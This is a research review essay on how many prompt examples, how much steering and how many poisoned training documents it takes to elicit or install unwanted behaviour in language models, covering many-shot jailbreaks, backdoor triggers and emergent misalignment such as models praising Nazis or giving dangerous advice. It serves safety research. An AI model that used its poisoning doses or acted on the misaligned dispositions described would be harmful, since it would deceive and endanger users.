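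Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with up to 10 examples and, for supervised fine-tuning, tested with up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with 8 to 65 examples and tested with up to 48. Perhaps the training generalises to new questions but only poorly to prompts longer than those used in training.

Ackerman and Panickssery's model could still learn harmless patterns from examples, so the slope for a bad behaviour can change separately from the general ability to learn from examples. This makes the slope more informative than it first appeared. But a flat curve doesn't prove that the disposition is gone. The training may have taught the model to recognise prompts of this kind, in which case a different method of eliciting the behaviour could still work.

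### Examples as evidence

The power law cannot describe the model's behaviour with no examples, because the term *n*^(−α) is infinite at *n* = 0. This limits its use for studying latent dispositions. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a curve that has a definite value at *n* = 0.

They treated the model as if it were uncertain which of several tasks it is doing. With two tasks, say answering as a harmful character and answering as a normal assistant, the model starts with some odds on the harmful one, called the prior odds. Bayes' rule then says that each example multiplies the odds by how much more probable that example is under the harmful task than under the normal one. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are those two probabilities, then after *n* examples:

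odds = prior odds × (*P*₁/*P*₂)^(*kn*)

The efficiency *k* allows an example to count for more or less than one full update. The probability that the next answer is harmful is the average of *P*₁ and *P*₂, weighted by the current probabilities of the two tasks.

With prior odds of 1 to 99, *P*₁ = 0.8, *P*₂ = 0.4 and *k* = 1, each example doubles the odds. After seven examples the odds are 128 to 99, so the harmful task has a probability of 56%. The next answer is harmful with probability 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.4, or about 63%. The curve levels off at 80%, the rate at which the harmful character gives harmful answers. Training that cut the prior odds a thousandfold would delay the curve by only about ten examples, because ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024.

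Arora and colleagues used the formula to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant, using harmful requests and three personality tests. The trained version had lower priors for the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the estimated probability of the unsafe task still approached its maximum. This agrees with what Anil and colleagues found by tracking the intercept.

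Their experiments on small models, trained from scratch on artificial text from five sources, show that further training can do more than lower a prior. Light fine-tuning on one source mainly changed the prior odds, while heavier fine-tuning also changed the probabilities the models gave to text within each source. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changed these probabilities too, and even weakened the source it was meant to favour. The amount and kind of safety training may therefore affect whether a behaviour survives with only its prior odds reduced.

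### Adding steering to the sum

Bigelow and colleagues use one formula to describe how both prompt examples and steering affect the log-odds that a model gives the answer that fits some target persona. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing the examples equal the prior log-odds plus the evidence from the examples.

Steering changes the prior, which is how likely the persona is before the model sees any examples. Suppose the model's log-odds for the persona depend on a weighted sum of its activation *v*, with weights that point in the same direction as the steering vector *d*. Steering with strength *m* then adds *a*·*m* to the log-odds, where *a* is proportional to the squared length of *d*. This amount is the same for every prompt, so Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change in the prior.

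The examples supply the evidence. If every example fits the persona and all of them count equally, the evidence grows in proportion to their number *N*. Measured curves grow more slowly than that, so Bigelow and colleagues borrowed the power law and let the *n*th example contribute *An*^(−α), with *α* between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions of *N* examples gives approximately the integral of *An*^(−α) from 0 to *N*, which is *A*/(1 − *α*) times *N*^(1−α). With *γ* standing for *A*/(1 − *α*), the complete formula is:

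log-odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + *γN*^(1−α)

The constant *b* is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. (One intermediate equation in the paper reverses the signs, but the final formula uses the signs shown here.) The probability of the persona's answer is 1/(1 + *e*^(−log-odds)), so it follows an S-shaped curve in both *m* and *N*^(1−α).

The crossover point *N*\* is the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes as likely as the alternative. There the log-odds are zero, and solving for *N* gives:

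*N*\* = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*)/*γ*]^(1/(1−α))

This holds as long as *a*·*m* + *b* is negative. If it is positive, the persona is already ahead without any examples.

### Exchanging one dose for the other

In a hypothetical model with *b* = −6, *γ* = 1, *α* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, the persona's answer has a probability of 0.25% without steering or examples. Since *N*^(0.5) is the square root of *N*, the crossover comes when √*N* reaches 6, at 36 examples. Steering towards the persona at *m* = 1 adds 2 to the log-odds, so √*N* only has to reach 4, which takes 16 examples. Steering away from it at *m* = −1 raises the crossover to 64 examples.

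| Examples *N* | *m* = −1 | *m* = 0 | *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.25% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Each column repeats its neighbour, shifted up or down by one row, so an experimenter can exchange examples for steering. A prompt with 36 examples and no steering has the same effect as one with 16 examples and one unit of steering.

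Steering replaces more examples in a long prompt because each example there contributes less. Starting from 36 examples, one unit of steering replaces 20 of them, while one unit in the opposite direction takes 28 more examples to offset. For small changes around *N* examples, steering replaces examples at a rate of *aN*^α/(*γ*(1 − *α*)) per unit of strength, which is 16 when *N* is 16 and 32 when *N* is 64.

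Rarity also increases the number of examples needed more than the steering strength needed. With *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, an unsteered behaviour that starts at 1% reaches 50% at about 21 examples, and one that starts at 0.01% reaches it at about 85. The second behaviour is a hundred times rarer and needs four times as many examples, but only twice the steering strength.

Two interventions that look harmless alone may therefore be harmful together. In the table, 16 examples without steering give 12% and one unit of steering without examples gives 2%, but the two together give 50%.

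Bigelow and colleagues borrowed the power law, but their formula does not reproduce it at large doses. When the log-odds are high, −log *P* is close to *e* raised to minus the log-odds, which falls faster than any power of *N*. The difference is invisible on a graph of probabilities, because both curves are then close to 100%. It would matter to someone using either formula to estimate how rarely a model fails after a very long prompt.

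### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each describing a persona. The personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied the number of examples across 25 values from 0 to 128. For each value, they drew 100 random sequences of examples and averaged the probability of the persona's answer. They repeated this at many steering strengths and used 29 of them, which gave 725 averages for each combination of persona and model.

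They then fitted *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* to the data from most of the steering strengths and predicted the averages at the rest. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measurements, averaged over the five personas. Predicted and measured crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. The crossover correlation was also 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the predicted averages again had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model showed readily from the start, such as an interest in science.

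Four parameters are few for 725 values, and the success with crossover points is more impressive because a curve could have the right overall shape and still turn in the wrong place. But the researchers held out only steering strengths. They did not test whether parameters from one persona or model would predict another, or whether short prompts would predict long ones. Long stretches of the curves also lie near 100%, where almost any S-shaped formula would fit well.

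Averaging can also hide abrupt changes in individual sequences. If the model switches abruptly in every sequence, but after 10 examples in one and after 40 in another, the average over 100 sequences could still be a smooth S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than the raw data, so the fit does not show that the model changes gradually in any single conversation.

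The formula also stops working when steering is too strong. It held for strengths between −3 and 3 for the three darker personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Outside those ranges, even after a long run of examples, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards 50%, as if the model were guessing, rather than towards the 0% or 100% that the formula predicts. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the persona in a way that adding a vector cannot influence, that their method may have produced a poor vector, or that the model may not represent the persona at all.

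### What a crossover point says about a disposition

In the formula, the crossover point depends on both the model's initial disposition (*b*) and the effect of each example (*γ*), so a low crossover point does not necessarily mean a strong disposition. With *α* = 0.5, a model with *b* = −3 and *γ* = 1 crosses over at 9 examples, and so does a model with *b* = −6 and *γ* = 2. With no examples in the prompt, the first model gives the persona's answer 5% of the time and the second 0.25% of the time.

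In practice, differences in learning speed are probably confused with differences in disposition. Llama-3.1-70B took on the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. That could mean the large model was closer to being a psychopath, but Anil and colleagues had already found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learn faster from examples on many tasks. Comparing crossover points between models of different ability therefore partly measures how well they learn.

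The choice of questions can also move the crossover. In Llama-3.1-8B, narcissism had a later crossover than the other personas, and steering affected it less. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the narcissism examples may be weaker evidence of the persona, which would explain why both the examples and steering had less effect. If so, the late crossover reflects the questionnaire more than how narcissistic the model is.

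The parameter closest to a disposition is *b*, but *b* is just the model's starting log-odds, which an experimenter can measure without a curve. The curve adds an estimate of how many examples of a particular kind it takes to make the behaviour common, which is useful for judging risk. Comparisons of crossover points are most informative when they use the same model, examples and questions, for instance before and after safety training.

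Even a good fit to the formula does not show whether the examples elicited a latent disposition or taught the model a new behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on examples that labelled sentences about finance with "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped around. A model is unlikely to have a latent disposition to use this particular wrong labelling, so it has to learn the rule from the prompt. The model needed many more examples than it did for the personas, but the formula still predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.96.

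The effects of steering and examples can add up neatly in the output even if the two change the activations in different ways, so being able to trade one for the other doesn't show that they do the same thing inside the model. When Bigelow and colleagues built steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples, the direction changed sharply as soon as they added the first one. The new vectors also had a weaker effect than the original when all were scaled to the same length.

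### Does the model hold beliefs?

Bigelow and colleagues describe both interventions as changing the model's belief in a concept, but the formula only requires that each intervention add something to the log-odds. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for example, steering does this by multiplying token probabilities, without involving beliefs.

Other formulas also fit the curves from prompt examples. On seven real models, Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian formula with two versions of the power law and a logistic curve. The average errors ranged only from 16.0% to 16.8% of the mean probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim that language models are Bayesian. On the artificial data, however, their formula gave the best predictions of the rest of a curve from its first 5%. It also correctly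 recovered roughly equal priors for the five sources.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a stricter requirement, the martingale property. Suppose a forecaster gives "Yes" a probability of 30%, draws the next answer from that forecast, adds it to the data and forecasts again. A Bayesian's new forecast may be higher or lower than 30%, but it must average 30%, because invented data contain no new information. Falck and colleagues found that language models violate this requirement, and that their uncertainty does not shrink with more data as Bayes' rule requires. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. A formula can still describe average behaviour well if the process only resembles Bayesian updating.

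In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account. They argue that each example acts like a step of fine-tuning on that example, although the weights do not change. They recorded the activations of two small models at the last token of a harmful request. As the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16, the activations moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. However, their approximation averages over the examples, so unless the size of the step grows with the number of examples, it predicts that 16 similar examples would move the model no further than one.

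Their defence is a problem for any account that simply counts examples. Adding a single example of a refusal after the harmful request substantially reduced the attack's success. In Bigelow and colleagues' derivation, an example that contradicts the persona should cancel only one that supports it. Anil and colleagues placed refusals before a prompt with 205 harmful examples, which lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, but a written warning before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. A Bayesian can reply that a warning or a well-placed refusal is stronger evidence than a single harmful example. If so, the number of examples is a good measure of dose only when the examples are alike and nothing else in the prompt opposes them.

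Steering moves activations in a straight line, which may also be a simplification. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 a series of numbers drawn from a bell curve and found that its representations of the curve's centre and spread lay on curved surfaces. If personas are represented similarly, a short push in a straight line would stay near the surface but a long one would leave it, which might be why the formula fails at high steering strengths.

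### When examples change unrelated answers

In-context emergent misalignment occurs when a few examples of one narrow kind of bad advice make a model's answers to unrelated questions harmful. It resembles the emergent misalignment that fine-tuning can cause, but the weights stay the same. Afonin and colleagues (2025) reported it in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made it stronger.

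*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a dose-response curve for this effect in a more recent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers put examples of either reckless financial advice or false beliefs in the prompt, asked 64 questions, mostly on other subjects, and had another model judge the answers. The table shows the share of coherent answers that the judge counted as misaligned.

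| Examples in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 41% | 40% | 40% | 27% | 9% | 14% | 8% |
| False beliefs | 3% | 16% | 14% | 17% | 16% | 9% | 13% |

The financial curve peaks at the smallest dose tested and then falls. A formula in which every example adds to the log-odds cannot produce this decline. Liu and colleagues found that refusals became more common in longer prompts, and they used only one set of examples for the whole curve. The decline could come from the particular examples or the length of the prompt rather than the number of examples.

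The format of the examples mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues tested ten different sets of eight answers in two formats. When the answers appeared in a series of example prompts and responses, with the last response left for the model to fill in, about 30% of the model's answers to the 64 questions were misaligned. When the same text appeared as excerpts from documents, fewer than 1% were. In a separate test, asking the model to continue in the style of the excerpts raised the misaligned share from 0% to 68%, while the same request with safe excerpts left it at 0%.

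The dose here is therefore harmful text whose pattern the model continues. This makes it harder to tell whether the curve reveals a latent tendency towards recklessness or a general tendency to keep up whatever character the prompt has established. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following would predict the same results.

The effect also varied greatly between models. With financial examples, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. Several open models from Qwen and Mistral showed no consistent effect with up to 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers from each model in each condition. Even if those answers were independent, zero out of 32 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 9%, not far below Grok's 11%.

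## How many poisoned examples does it take to install a behaviour?

About 250 poisoned documents can install a simple backdoor in a language model, whether the model trains on 6 billion tokens of text or 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from pretraining 72 models. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, much of it from the public web. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model.

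### Three doses in 72 models

The backdoor linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. This gives eight combinations of model size and data amount, each with three doses and three random seeds.

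The response was the rise in perplexity when the trigger appeared. Perplexity is *e* raised to the cross-entropy, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it worked in every combination of model and data, and perplexity rose by more than 200.

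The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, so a share about 22 times smaller had much the same effect.

Three doses are too few to show where the threshold lies between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, but Souly and colleagues also measured the response during training. A model halfway through a run with 500 poisoned documents has seen about 250 of them. Models of different sizes began to produce gibberish after similar numbers of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

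### Why the dose is a count

In the main comparison, the larger models also trained on more clean text. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out a real effect of diluting the poisoned examples. The runs with half and double the usual data avoid this problem by varying the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed, and the attack worked about equally well in all of them.

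Souly and colleagues ran a stronger test using fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. When they varied the total dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. A formula fitted to their results gives a half-maximal dose of roughly 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, 19 in 10,000 and 20 in 100,000. The poisoned share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%, while the count rises by less than a fifth. In the formula, the required count grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same range, so extrapolating from this one to much larger datasets is unreliable.

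The Bayesian account of prompt examples suggests why clean data matter so little. A clean document that does not contain the trigger is about equally probable whether or not the trigger leads to gibberish, so it leaves the odds of that link almost unchanged, and only the poisoned documents shift them. A model in training does not literally apply Bayes' rule, and later updates can erase what earlier ones taught. But as long as little is erased, we would expect the effect to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

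### Examples or updates?

A model trains on batches of many examples. For each batch, it averages the weight changes computed from the individual examples, then updates the weights once. A single update can therefore include one poisoned example or hundreds.

Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. However, when they placed the poisoned examples more densely in the training data, it took more of them to reach the same success rate.

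They hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of *sequential gradient steps*, or separate updates, on poisoned data. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so 1,024 poisoned examples produce two updates at a density of 50% and about ten at 10%. Examples in the same batch act on the same weights and largely repeat one another, whereas each new update starts from what the model has already learned.

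If this is right, the number of poisoned documents is only a proxy for the number of updates that contain poison. The two are nearly the same when 250 documents are spread through a long training run, since few of them share a batch. If batches were so large that each held many poisoned documents, there would be far fewer poisoned updates than documents. The dose also depends on how densely each batch is poisoned, since denser batches needed slightly fewer poisoned updates.

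The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A count such as 250 is therefore comparable between experiments only if the training settings are similar.

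The evidence is mixed on whether the timing of poisoning matters. Pythia learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches whether it was a quarter, half or nearly all of the way through pretraining, so the amount of clean text it had already seen made no difference. In Llama, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the start of fine-tuning, but about 100 were needed at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

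### How long the backdoor lasts

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues compared three ways of mixing poisoned examples into the training data, each of which had brought the success rate close to 100%. The backdoors then faded at different speeds, and one that weakened faster than another at first was stronger after 3,000 steps. Two models can therefore have nearly the same success rate right after poisoning and still differ in how firmly they have learned the behaviour.

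Clean training also made one backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. These false alarms soon became rare, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour reduced it faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought the rate in Pythia close to zero.

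In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more complex behaviour and measured it after three further stages of clean training. They counted a success if the behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts. In a model with 4 billion parameters, about 500,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 20%, while 50,000 gave 0.8% and 2,500 gave 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between the last two is probably noise. Still, 2,500 documents had very little effect here, so 250 is not a general constant. The experiment does not show how much of this is due to the more complex behaviour and how much to the additional training.

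### Larger models and smaller doses

In most studies, larger models need less poisoned data to learn a behaviour. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Larger models learned significantly more from examples of compliance with harmful requests and from politically biased answers. They also tended to learn more from examples of a backdoor that inserted flaws into code, but this trend could have been chance (*p* = 0.13). In the Gemma 2 family, larger models seemed to learn less. The backdoor trend becomes significant without that family, but Bowen and colleagues singled it out after seeing the results.

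An earlier experiment, reported in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), found a similar pattern. With 100 poisoned examples in the training data, a model with 3 billion parameters made the intended errors more than twice as often as one with 770 million.

Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations. Larger models may learn faster from any data, or their safety training may be easier to undo. Only the second would concern a disposition that safety training had masked. They suggest checking whether the trend is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour, but did not run that test.

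The most detailed curve comes from low-rank adapters. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to label prompts as malicious or benign. Lelle planted examples in which a trigger phrase changed the answer to "benign". The table shows how often the trigger worked. The values from 15 to 24 are averages over three runs.

| Poisoned examples | 10 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 20 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
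|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2% | 31% | 39% | 56% | 73% | 69% | 92% | 94% | 100% |

Finer measurements show that success climbs gradually between 10 and 24 poisoned examples, with the log-odds rising by about half a unit per example on average. Lelle at first tested only a few doses, so success seemed to jump from 2% at 10 examples to 100% at 25.

Results varied most between runs midway up the curve. At 22 poisoned examples, the standard deviation was 22 percentage points. Lelle attributes this to which examples were poisoned, but the random seed also changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data.

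In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the whole transition happened at smaller doses. Five examples gave 58% success, compared with 0% in the smaller model, and 15 were enough for the full effect. Adapter capacity also mattered. With 25 examples, adapters of rank 16 and 32 reached 100%, but those of rank 8 averaged 53%.

The gap between these numbers and 250 is smaller than it looks, because each adapter went through its data between five and six times. With 23 poisoned examples, that makes about 130 exposures. Lelle also used the same 546 clean examples throughout, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together, and the curve can't show which mattered. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied both across 161 fine-tuning runs. It found that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor forms but not how strong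 it is, and that none formed with fewer than 750.

A larger dose also changed which inputs set off the backdoor in Lelle's adapters. The trigger cited a particular internet standard. With 20 poisoned examples, citations of other internet standards worked about half as often as the original. With 50, they worked almost as often, although citations of other kinds of authority still worked only 17% of the time. The adapter seems to have gone from nearly memorising a phrase to recognising a type of citation, so measuring only the original trigger's success rate would miss part of what the extra examples taught it.

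### Theories of what a backdoor costs

Seddik and Seddik (2026) studied a classifier simple enough to solve exactly in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*. It sorts points into two classes, each a cloud around its own centre. The attacker takes a share *π* of the points in one class, moves them a distance *α* in a fixed direction, and relabels them as the other class. The shift is the trigger and *α* is its strength. The theory gives the strength needed for the trained classifier to mislabel new points that carry the trigger.

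Suppose first that the classifier can't learn new features and only takes a weighted sum of its inputs. The poisoned points shift its weights in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to *πα*. Adding the trigger to a new point moves it a distance *α* in that direction, which shifts the classifier's output towards the wrong label by an amount proportional to *πα*². To keep that shift in output constant as the poisoned share *π* shrinks, *α* has to grow in proportion to *π*^(−1/2).

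If a classifier learns features, the trigger strength *α* can grow more slowly as the share *π* of poisoned examples falls. Seddik and Seddik add a term that squares the input along one direction, and assume that training has aligned this direction with the trigger. The poison gives this term a coefficient proportional to *πα*², and squaring the trigger contributes another *α*². The trigger's push is therefore proportional to *πα*⁴, so *α* only has to grow as *π*^(−1/4). If the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger without feature learning but only 10 times stronger with it.

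Simulations based on the statistics of image datasets matched both exponents. An ordinary network that learned features needed a weaker trigger than one that did not learn features. Seddik and Seddik did not test language models.

They present the result as a mechanism for the near-constant count, but a near-constant count doesn't follow from it. With or without feature learning, the success of a trigger of fixed strength depends on the poisoned share of the corpus. If the corpus grows by a factor of 20 and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger has to be about 2.1 times stronger with feature learning and 4.5 times stronger without it. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and didn't need a stronger one for larger corpora.

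Another part of the theory may explain more. The trigger's effect depends on its strength relative to how much the clean data vary in the same direction. (The paper's text says that large variation in that direction makes the attack easier, but its formula implies the opposite.) A phrase that never occurs in clean text is an extreme case, because clean text hardly varies in that direction. Its effective strength might then be so great that even a tiny share of poisoned examples is enough. This fits the Bayesian argument that clean documents provide no evidence against the link.

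A stronger trigger can also make an attack weaker. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, distinguish a trigger's strength in training from its strength in use. An attacker may have to use a small sticker on a real road sign, for instance, but can exaggerate it in the training images. For linear models, Flynn and colleagues proved that success first rises with the training strength *α* and then falls. With one standard way of measuring errors, the weight that the model learns to give the trigger is approximately:

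weight = *Aα*/(*B* + *Cα*²)

If *A*, *B* and *C* are all 1, the weight is 0.4 at *α* = 0.5, peaks at 0.5 when *α* = 1, and drops to about 0.1 at *α* = 10. When the trigger is very strong, a small weight is enough to classify the poisoned examples, so training doesn't increase it further. That small weight then has little effect when the trigger appears at normal strength. An image-recognition network showed the same rise and fall. Seddik and Seddik find no such decline because they use equal strengths in training and testing. A fixed phrase is also the same in training and testing, so this effect probably played no part in the language-model experiments above.

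### New links and old preferences

Souly and colleagues paired an arbitrary phrase with random tokens, so their models can't have had a latent disposition to respond to it with gibberish. Yet 250 documents were enough to create one. A small effective dose therefore doesn't by itself show that a disposition was already there. The training acted like what philosophers call a fink, because it produced the tendency that the test then detected. A later section covers attempts to measure in bits what training adds.

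Pythia could already write some German, and Llama could presumably have answered many harmful requests if its safety training had not led it to refuse. For those backdoors, a small dose may well depend on an existing ability, and one could object that poisoning added only the link between trigger and behaviour. But being able to write German does not give a model a tendency to do so after a particular phrase. The objection also hardly applies to the backdoor that produces random tokens, since that takes almost no ability.

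Giving the same dose for many different targets would be more informative, because it would show whether a model moves further towards those it already favours. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a "teacher" model to love some target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that detectably referred to the target and fine-tuned "student" models on the rest. The students named the target as their favourite far more often after this training.

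In this experiment, the share of poison mattered more than the count. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Draganov and colleagues note that this contrasts with the result from Souly and colleagues, but they tested the effect of share for only one target, Catholicism, in one model. The absence of a trigger could explain the difference. Clean answers to everyday requests train a model to respond without the bias, whereas clean documents that never contain a trigger phrase don't teach it how to respond to that phrase. If so, dilution should matter for harmful data without a trigger, which the next section covers.

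Draganov and colleagues tested the effect of existing preferences using 30 public figures and three versions of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters). Before fine-tuning, they asked each model which figure in every pair it found more admirable. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples favouring one figure and measured how much more often it named that figure as a favourite. Figures that a model already preferred tended to gain more, but Draganov and colleagues call this only a "soft positive trend". The trend was clearest in the smaller models and noisy in the largest, even though more of the figures gained in the largest model.

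Even a clear trend could come partly from measuring the effect in probability rather than log-odds. Before training, a model is probably slightly more likely to name a figure it prefers, so the same increase in log-odds produces a larger rise in probability for that figure. Training could therefore raise the log-odds equally for all 30 figures and still appear to work better for the favourites. The existing preference would then have raised the starting probability without making the model easier to influence.

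## How does broad misbehaviour grow with harmful data and longer fine-tuning?

When harmful training examples contain no trigger, broad misbehaviour usually becomes more common as their share of the data rises and as fine-tuning continues. The dose at which it begins depends heavily on the kind of data. In experiments on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, bad health advice had a measurable effect when it made up a quarter of the examples. Insecure code had to make up three quarters of the examples in one study, and had no effect even at 90% in another.

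### The original result

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered and named emergent misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Betley and colleagues also trained control models on secure code written for the same requests, and others on the same insecure code but with users asking for it, for instance to teach a security class. Neither kind became broadly misaligned. The secure control shows that fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause the effect. The educational control shows that the dose depends on more than the amount of insecure code, which was the same as in the original insecure dataset. They suggested that the request changes what the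 answer implies about the assistant, since giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user suggests malice and giving it to a teacher who asked for it doesn't.

Later work showed that the educational control can also produce misaligned answers. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 on the educational data. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question was surrounded by a note about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. The educational data had almost no such effect in GPT-4o (0.3%).

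The size of the original effect also depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) point out that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.2% after fine-tuning on secure code. The average alignment score was 32 points lower after insecure code on a question offering the model a wish, but only 2 points lower on a question about what to do with an annoying husband.

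### The share of bad data

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, with the share of wrong examples ranging from 10% to 90%. They then asked the models questions not directly about the training subject, and another model rated each answer from 1 (good) to 5 (evil). The first three rows of the table show the share of answers rated 4 or 5. The last row shows how often the models trained on code wrote poor or dangerous code.

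| Share of wrong examples | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil answers, obviously wrong finance data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 22.5% |
| Evil answers, subtly wrong finance data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 38.9% |
| Evil answers, wrong code | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Poor or dangerous code, wrong code | 3% | 5% | 10% | 29% | 49% |

The models wrote steadily worse code as the share of bad code in the fine-tuning data increased, but they never gave an evil answer. Bad finance data produced evil answers only when it made up more than half of the examples. Learning the narrow habit and generalising it are therefore separate responses that begin at different doses.

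The paper contradicts itself about small doses. In its discussion, 10% to 25% wrong data is said to have raised harmful output tenfold, but its results section describes the effect as insignificant, and the table supports the results section. Its figures for evil answers are identical for health and finance, presumably because the finance figures were copied by mistake, so they aren't evidence about health.

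The zeros may also be partly due to how Ouyang and colleagues generated the answers. They had the model always choose its most probable token instead of sampling tokens, so a misaligned answer with a probability of 10% would rarely appear, however many questions they asked.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also used GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. On their 44 test questions, mild misalignment first appeared when 75% of the data was insecure code, or when 25% was subtly wrong health advice. A more sensitive test might detect it at lower shares.

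An internal measurement did respond earlier. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in misaligned models, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective one responds to speech by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

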